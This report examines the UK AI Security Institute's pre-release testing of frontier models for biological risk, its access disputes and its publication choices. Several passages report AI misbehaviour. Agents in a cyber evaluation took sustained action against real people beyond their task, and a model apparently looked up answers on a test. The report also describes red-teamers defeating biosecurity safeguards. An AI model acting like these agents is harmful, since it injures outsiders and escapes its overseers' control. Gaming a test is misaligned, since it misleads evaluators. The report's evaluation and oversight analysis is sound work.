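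Tier 1 could fail to flag a model that needs Tier 2 testing in at least two ways. First, Tier 1 involves less elicitation, so it may understate what the model can do. AISI once raised a model's cybersecurity score by nearly 10 percentage points in two weeks by working on a scaffold, and a model could miss the Tier 2 trigger by less than that. Second, the trigger depends on improvement over the previous best model, and a saturated test can't measure that improvement.

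Pre-release test results can also become outdated. AISI would like to test a model again when its developer makes a significant change, such as adding web search or letting customers fine-tune it, or when outsiders find new ways to improve its performance. It would also like to test models during training if they become more capable than the previous best model. Testing only before release is a compromise, though AISI considers it a big improvement on waiting until the public has the model.

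### Drafting the report before the model arrives

AISI does as much of the work as it can before it gets access to a model. Its staff design the experiments and draft the report, and its research directors and outside advisers review both while there is still time to make changes. AISI compares this to preregistration, which Active Site used for its laboratory trial.

The plan covers the risk models behind the tests, the tasks, the baselines, the scoring, and how staff will analyse and present the results. It also covers the general form of the findings, including the headline claims staff expect to make. In the bread example, the draft might contain the sentence "The chatbot scored __% on the quiz, compared with 60% for professional bakers." The questions, marking guidance and bakers' score would already be final, with only the chatbot's score left to add.

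The plan leaves the final prompts, scaffold set-up and settings such as temperature open, because the best choices vary from model to model. It includes a procedure or guidelines for finding them. Testers could use this flexibility to keep adjusting a model until they got the score they expected, but AISI limits that risk by using separate tasks for development and for the final test.

Preregistration saves time when a release is days away and makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. It doesn't show how worrying a score is, because AISI had not yet defined which results would put a model above a capability threshold. AISI also doesn't mention a public register in its description. Its own reviewers can compare the finished report with the plan, but outsiders have to trust that they do.

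### What AISI needs from developers

AISI asks for both the version of each model planned for release and a helpful-only version, with control over the other safeguards and permission to fine-tune. It also asks for regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the company staff who know most about evaluating the model. They can explain which elicitation techniques work, which safeguards the released model will have, and how the model did on the company's own tests. AISI can then check its results against the company's. For example, if the company got 70% on a similar test and AISI got 40%, AISI may have set something up badly.

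This makes an independent tester rely partly on the company's advice. In its most recent assessment, SecureBio accepted OpenAI's suggestions about elicitation but kept control of its methods.

AISI also wants to keep its tests secret from the companies. It mentions guarantees that they won't log its questions, because logged questions could end up in a later model's training data. But a company that knows too little about a test has no reason to trust the result and may not know what to fix. In 2024, AISI was still working out how much to share and how to tell a developer about findings that might affect national security.

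AISI also needs enough time to finish its tests, check the results and report to the developer before release. It has considered doing most of the testing on a "proxy" model, an earlier version similar enough to the one the developer plans to release. This could add weeks of testing time, but AISI doesn't yet know how to define "similar enough" or confirm that the results still apply to the final version.

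### Three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

The dates in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) show how quickly an outside assessment can happen. SecureBio is a private organisation, so AISI's schedule for the same model may have differed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access | 0 |
| 30 October | It delivers its first findings | 4 |
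| 6 November | It receives updated versions | 11 |
| 13 November | It delivers its final report | 18 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 22 |

The first findings came within the few days that AISI allows for Tier 1 tests. The whole assessment took less than three weeks. That would be enough time for AISI's first two tiers if each took about a week, but not for the third. OpenAI received the final report four days before release, which might be long enough to adjust a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again.

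SecureBio found no clear step change in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological ability compared with earlier models. The model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra. It also did slightly better on human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

The result on ReproBAIT, the test of rebuilding biological software, is harder to reconcile with these findings. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published tools' performance, depending on the task. In the study published in October, no agent had clearly rebuilt the hardest program. High scores on this test can be misleading, since GPT-5.6 Sol looked up its answers, and the conditions may have differed between the two evaluations. Still, whether evaluators find the kind of jump that would trigger AISI's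 third tier may depend on which tests they look at.

#### Why the version matters

SecureBio tested several versions of the same model with different safeguards. It found a gap in an early version's refusals, and OpenAI then supplied a corrected version.

If SecureBio had tested only the early version, its report would have described a weakness that OpenAI fixed before release. It would have missed that weakness if it had tested only the corrected version, or only the versions with the full set of safeguards planned for the public, which refused throughout. A statement that "the model refuses" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version and which safeguards were on.

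On the virology test, by contrast, the four versions that SecureBio plotted all scored between about 59% and 62%. This is unsurprising, since they shared an underlying model and the scores left out refused questions. But it suggests that AISI's idea of testing an earlier model would work better for measuring ability than for measuring safeguards. Testing an early version might give a good estimate of the final model's ability if the developer does little further training. Developers can change safeguards right up to release, so evaluators need to test them on the version that people will use.

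### Why safeguards need separate tests

AISI tests safeguards as a separate area, alongside misuse, effects on society and autonomous systems. A model that refuses to answer can get the same score as one that doesn't know the answers, so a developer needs to measure separately how much the model could help and how reliably its safeguards prevent that help.

To measure a model's ability, testers remove as many obstacles as they can and help the model do well, whereas to measure its safeguards, they leave the obstacles in place and act like someone trying to misuse it. Red-teamers at AISI test safeguards this way and give the results to the companies. One red-teamer told The New York Times that the companies try to fix the problems and then report back.

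SecureBio considers it important to have both trained refusals and filters, because a filter may fail or developers may turn it off for users they trust. Testers who examine only the complete system can't tell how much protection would be left without the filter.

A good safeguard also has to allow harmless work. SecureBio has a test that mixes ordinary biology questions with ambiguous and high-risk ones. In its mid-2026 assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk requests and answered 99% of the harmless ones. The best models on the test refused more than 90% of the high-risk requests. Evaluators need both figures because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the high-risk requests but be useless to biologists.

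Results from safeguard tests may also go out of date sooner than results from ability tests. A model's knowledge stays much the same unless someone trains it further, but one new method of defeating its safeguards could invalidate a reassuring result from a month earlier.

### Keeping the tests themselves secure

Testers can create risks too. The AI Security Institute warned in 2024 that testers might produce a more dangerous system than the one they received. For example, a helpful-only model that they have fine-tuned and connected to software tools may be more useful to an attacker than anything the company sells. Testers also hold companies' commercial secrets and records of how models could be misused.

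AISI therefore restricts access to named groups of staff who need it for their work. It uses one code name for each main company and another for each pre-deployment exercise, so people outside the testing team can't easily tell which model it is working on. It also regularly arranges attempts to break into its own systems to find weaknesses.

In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, reports that staff had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed the design of the tests and the environments in which agents work. AISI could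 then resume most of its evaluation activity, though it said more work remained.

The pause concerned cybersecurity, but the same conflict could affect tests in biology. AISI had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. A test without internet access is safer but may underestimate what the agent can do. AISI's plasmid tests, for instance, required models to fetch entries from an online database, so testers need either a controlled connection or a local copy of the data. ReproBAIT avoided the problem by giving agents the training data and no internet access, but its results don't show how much more an agent could have done online.

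Security work also takes time away from testing. A pause from August to late September is longer than SecureBio's whole assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, so a developer could start and finish a round of pre-deployment testing during such a pause.

### The access AISI gets in 2026

AISI's access to new models changed several times during 2026. In April, it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The New York Times. It published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In September, Anthropic withheld the later Mythos 5.1 from AISI and offered it only to a set of American organisations.

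The White House asked for new models to be withheld from AISI, and an American official said the reason was that US systems should be secure before partners received them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. Earlier in the year, the US government had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

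The request came as the companies were launching new products. On 22 September, Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI regained access after 17 days, almost as long as the 18 days that SecureBio's whole assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra took. A delay that long could use up all the time testers have before a release.

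The reversal let American developers share models with AISI again without defying their own government (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), but it didn't require them to. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But he warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

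By early December, AISI had tested both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated computer network, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. This confirms that AISI had access to both models, but not that it had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before the release on 17 November or ran biology tests on that model.

AISI wants permission to fine-tune models as well as early access to them. Without that permission, it may be unable to run some of the tests it considers important, even if it gets a model on time.

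### The legal position in December 2026

No British law requires a company to give AISI a model, so the institute relies on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that changing this would require legislation.

The government doesn't plan to introduce such a law soon. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four principles. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks. Burnham told MPs that these experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. But in the accompanying statement, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office only asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The only bill named in the statement is the Cyber Security and Resilience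 Bill, which is about protecting essential services against cyberattacks.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory outside testing before public release, according to *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026). He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The government wants to agree common standards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), which also describes pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

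This is a serious objection, since the leading developers are American and could release a model elsewhere first. But the events of September show that Britain can lose early access even without passing a law. A legal duty would help AISI most if a company preferred not to cooperate. It would help much less if the US government told the company to withhold a model, because the company would then have to disobey one of the two governments, and the US government has more power over it. An international agreement that included the United States could address both problems. Until there is one, AISI will depend on the consent of the companies and the US government.

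## What the UK institute publishes, what it withholds and why

Anyone outside the companies and governments involved has to rely on what AISI chooses to publish, which was very little at first. AISI's December 2025 blog post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that until then AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. AISI has since published more, but it still describes its testing methods in far more detail than particular models' results in biology.

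### From colour names to real ones

In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential, because people who knew them might manipulate the tests. It said it would publish a selection of its results, leaving out some proprietary, sensitive or national security information.

AISI (2024) published its first technical blog post on its model tests three months later. It reported that several models had answered more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that AISI identified the five models only by colour, and that outsiders didn't know whether it had tested the latest versions. Readers therefore couldn't tell which models had performed this well.

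AISI's *Fourth progress report*, published the same day, says that AISI ran these tests in April on models that were already public, so the colour names weren't protecting an unreleased product. AISI may have used them to avoid ranking companies, since it has stressed in later publications that its results are not meant for comparing developers.

By November 2024 the UK institute was naming the models it tested. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint report on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after Anthropic released the model. (US AISI was the American government's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of today's US centre.) The two institutes ran separate tests and discussed their methods and findings. They had given Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model.

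On biology, the British institute wrote only that it "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The American institute published its own results in detail. It used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, the public test of practical biology, and compared the model with PhD-level experts. The last column of the table shows the largest standard error each score could have, in percentage points, calculated from the number of questions. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary with a different selection of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the score.

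| Subject of the questions | Number | Model compared with experts | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Slightly better | 2.0 |
| Tables in research papers | 244 | Similar | 3.2 |
| Figures in research papers | 181 | Significantly worse | 3.7 |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | Significantly worse | 4.8 |
| Molecular cloning | 33 | Significantly worse | 8.7 |

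This calculation shows that the cloning score is much less certain than the others. Readers can do it only because the institute published the number of questions.

The joint report also explains choices that affect the comparison. The experts could decline a question but the model had to choose an answer, so the American institute gave the experts the score of a random guess on every question they declined. For example, an expert who got 60 of 100 four-option questions right, got 20 wrong and declined 20 would have an adjusted score of 65%. The institute also published the model's results with and without biology software. The software significantly improved the model's score on sequences but had no clear effect on cloning.

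Outsiders can check most of this and repeat the test on the same public questions. But the results were easy to publish partly because they revealed so little about misuse. The questions were about ordinary laboratory research, and the American institute noted that it hadn't tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons or its ability to help with clearly dangerous work.

AISI was much more open about cybersecurity in the same report. It described its 47 tasks, 32 of them private, rated their difficulty, gave examples and quoted a typical prompt. It also reported that the new Claude solved 90% of the 29 easiest tasks at least once in ten attempts, compared with 82% for the previous version and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. AISI could evidently name models and publish detailed results without giving away most of its private tests, so its decision to withhold such details about biology was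 specific to that subject.

A second joint report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered OpenAI's o1 in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, gives the model's release date as 5 December in its summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. AISI announced the results on 18 December. Both joint evaluations took place before the models were released, but the institutes published the results afterwards.

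### Open methods, closed tests

In spring 2024, AISI made its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use and modify. Evaluators can use it to write prompts, give a model tools, hold long conversations with the model and have another model grade the answers. According to its blog's list of posts, AISI released dozens of ready-made tests for Inspect that November. It later added software for isolating agents during a test and analysing records of what they did.

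It also published the papers on question writing, long-form tasks, elicitation and automated graders that earlier sections describe. A specialist can use these papers to judge whether AISI's approach is sensible, and another institute can use them to copy it. But neither can check whether the rubric for a sensitive task includes the right criteria, because the worked example is about a harmless topic, petunias.

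The institute has published its scoring criteria and its instructions to graders, but not the test material or the names of the models it tested. Other researchers could run a similar test, but they couldn't check whether the institute's results are right.

The petunia example also shows how useful a little more detail can be. AISI reported how often its experts lowered the grader's scores, so readers know that the two disagreed and can consider which was right. If AISI had published only the percentage of feasible protocols, readers would not have known there was a problem.

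### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI published its fullest account of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented the trends report as a way to improve transparency and public understanding, and said it was not intended to recommend policies.

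The document gives the number of questions in the two main sets, the experts' average scores, and the number of times AISI repeated each test. This was usually ten, though it was 20 for the image-based laboratory questions. The AI Security Institute also explains how it calculated the error bars on its charts:

standard error = s / √n

Here n is the number of tasks, and s is the standard deviation of the model's success rates across them, or how much the rates vary from task to task. Suppose a chatbot averages 60% on 100 bread questions and s is 40 percentage points. The standard error is 40 divided by the square root of 100, or 4 points. An error bar of one standard error would run from 56% to 64%, but a 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 68%. Readers who mistake these bars for 95% intervals will think the results are more precise than they are.

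Many of the charts also show only the best score any model had reached by each date, so they don't show when a company released a model that did worse than earlier ones. AISI dates each model by its first release, even where it tested a later version. Older models may therefore look better than they were at release, and AISI warns that this could make progress look slower than it was.

The document doesn't name the models or their developers. The omission matters most in the chapter on safeguards. An expert took 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to defeat those of another system released six months later. This is good evidence that safeguards can improve. But AISI also found that safeguards differed greatly between recent systems, and a government department choosing between them can't tell from the document which company's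 safeguards are weak. AISI says it wanted to illustrate trends, not compare developers.

It also leaves out or barely covers whole areas of work. AISI writes that it assesses models against the companies' own capability thresholds, but it doesn't publish those assessments there. They may be its most useful results for judging whether a company was right to release a model. AISI's laboratory studies get only two sentences.

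### What AISI has published since

AISI promised regular editions of the *Trends Report* but had not published a second by late November 2026. Its blog lists two posts from that year under chemistry and biology, both dated 26 October. They are about specialised biological software, and neither measures how much a chatbot helps a person.

One of them, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), is about a safeguard for protein models that anyone can download. Developers remove certain data before training so that the model never learns from it. AISI found that this filtering was effective and selective but might not last if someone trained the model further.

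The other introduces ReproBAIT, the joint study with SecureBio in which agents tried to rebuild biological programs. The paper on that study is much more open than the *Trends Report*. Muthupandiyan and colleagues name the four models and give the score for each of the 72 attempts. These scores show variation that the averages conceal. Claude Opus 5 averaged 22.8% on the hardest program when it had the full paper, but its three scores were 7.4%, 60.0% and 1.1%. The researchers withheld the name and publication date of the commercial tool but published its results.

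AISI's chemistry and biology team shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to the institute's blog post about the study, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). The team therefore probably publishes only a small part of its work.

AISI's blog lists separate cybersecurity posts from 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, the last written with the US centre. It lists no similar post about a chatbot's biological abilities.

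### How good are the reasons for secrecy?

AISI withholds information because of the risk of misuse, the risk that someone will game the tests, commercial confidentiality and national security. Each reason justifies keeping some details secret, but together they don't obviously justify everything AISI leaves out.

AISI has good reason to withhold its most sensitive tasks, because the questions and marking guidance would show an attacker what its experts consider important and what a good answer contains. That reason hardly applies to a trial's basic statistics, which seem unlikely to help anyone make a virus. AISI published the odds ratio of 4.7 from its study of virology protocols without either group's success rate or the number of participants. Active Site published both for its laboratory trial while keeping sensitive material out of its tasks.

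Gaming is also a problem. A developer that trained a model on AISI's questions, even by accident, could raise the model's score without improving its general ability, so AISI has to keep most of its questions private. That reason doesn't apply to the number of people who took part in a trial, because knowing it wouldn't help a developer train a model to do better.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* proposes, as a compromise, that evaluators publish one example from a question set, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. On a test of 280 equally weighted questions, a model that had memorised one answer would gain at most 0.4 percentage points. Readers would learn from the example whether the test involves recalling a fact, diagnosing a problem or planning an experiment.

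Commercial confidentiality is easiest to justify before a model is released. AISI sees unreleased models and companies' secrets but has no legal right to either, so a company that felt badly treated could stop cooperating. That gives AISI reason to be careful about when it publishes and about revealing what companies have told it in confidence. The case for withholding the name of a model that has been on sale for months is weaker, especially since AISI publishes cybersecurity results for named models.

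National security is the hardest reason for outsiders to assess, because the evidence for it may be secret. A report that one public chatbot was unusually good at a dangerous task could direct attackers to it. Cybersecurity results could do the same, yet AISI publishes some of those. Perhaps it treats biology differently because defenders can respond to a cyber warning by fixing software, and can use the same models to find the flaws. There is no equally quick way to protect people from a new pathogen. This explanation is a guess, because AISI's public explanations don't go into this much detail.

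The main objection to this secrecy is that outsiders can't verify the findings. When AISI reports that the best model scored 60% higher than experts in biology, outsiders can't check whether the questions were relevant, the marking was fair or the experts were suitable. The companies and governments that receive fuller results may be able to check more, but a company wants to release its model, and a government may want a threat to look larger or smaller.

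*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, makes a similar criticism of the whole field. It finds that companies and government institutes are inconsistent in the details they provide when they publish results on dangerous capabilities. It argues that missing details make claims less credible and prevent others from repeating the tests. As a warning, it gives examples of companies that used selective or flawed evidence to defend their products, including tobacco companies and Volkswagen. Those examples apply better to AI companies than to AISI, which has nothing to sell. But honest testers also make mistakes, and outsiders can find them only if they have enough information.

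### A standard for reporting

STREAM, published in 2025, is a checklist of 28 criteria, in six groups, for reports on chemical and biological tests of a model. McCaslin and colleagues, from organisations including METR, SecureBio and the AI policy research organisation GovAI, wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and non-profits.

| Group | An example of what a report should state |
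|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which results would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability |
| Construction and grading | How many questions there were, and how evaluators checked the grading |
| Elicitation | Which version they tested, and which safeguards were on |
| Performance | The average score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline | Who the people in the comparison were, and how well they did |
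| Interpretation | How long staff had to interpret the results before release |

Meeting the minimum for a criterion earns partial credit, and meeting the fuller version earns full credit. The last group also covers whether staff disagreed about what the results meant, and what evidence would have shown their conclusion to be wrong.

When details are too sensitive to publish, the standard recommends that a company give them to an independent body, such as AISI, and print that body's statement in its report. This would answer much of the objection to companies' secrecy, because someone qualified would have seen the evidence, but AISI can't be the independent body for its own work. Another country's institute might review AISI's evidence instead. The American and British institutes worked closely enough in 2024 to discuss each other's methods, although both governments might still want to keep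 the same things secret.

STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test or the conclusions. A company could get full marks for a test made up of easy, irrelevant questions if it described the test well enough. Version 1 scores only question sets and similar tests of a model alone, though it includes some early guidance on trials with people.

### What the companies disclose

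*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, settled disagreements with help from a third, and invited the companies to object before finalizing the scores.

They found that 16 of the 23 criteria had been at least partly met by one report or another, eight of them fully. The reporting on any one test generally met far fewer. OpenAI's account of a test on laboratory protocols at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. Anthropic's best account of a test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19. No company published an example question or stated what would have changed its conclusion. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, and some other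 companies had published no reports on their leading models.

The omissions changed what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When the analysts added experts' scores from other sources, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version, which makes the model look better than it should.)

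OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on a virology test in which the model had to pick a single answer. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which they had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to show this difference, so readers of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology.

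The *Trends Report* gives no result for any model by name, but companies have continued to publish details about models they name. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes 16 pages on biology in OpenAI's November report. In one new test, the model has to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Readers can't see the results, because publishing them would spoil the test, but they can see that there are only 21 and treat the score with caution. However, OpenAI decides what goes into a report on its own product, so the extra detail doesn't make the report independent.

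### What the US and the EU ask for

The American government has also become less open in some ways. In August 2026, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI models but was not releasing it publicly. Two months later, the company Scale AI published a paper on a test of how models handle chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) explains that government specialists helped choose the test's scope and question categories. It was the first test to come from an agreement with the US centre, which Scale now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

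The European Union relies more on law. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce biological risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how signatories can meet this duty, and the European Commission also uses it to judge other companies' approaches. The companies report to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator can receive information that the public never sees.

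GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that companies still have considerable freedom in how they evaluate and report biological risk. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, which makes the results difficult to compare. They also pay less consistent attention to model versions available only to trusted customers, though these may carry different biological risks. The AI Office has little insight into how companies respond to worrying results.

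GovAI makes nine recommendations, including that companies report biological uplift in a standard format and state what they will do when a model reaches each capability threshold. Some would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

Without a standard format, one company might report an odds ratio from a trial comparing its model with the internet alone, while another reports a risk ratio from a trial comparing its model with last year's. The AI Office couldn't tell from those two numbers which model helped people more. A standard format would make the different measures and baselines obvious, but the companies would also have to run similar trials with similar people before the AI Office could compare the models properly.
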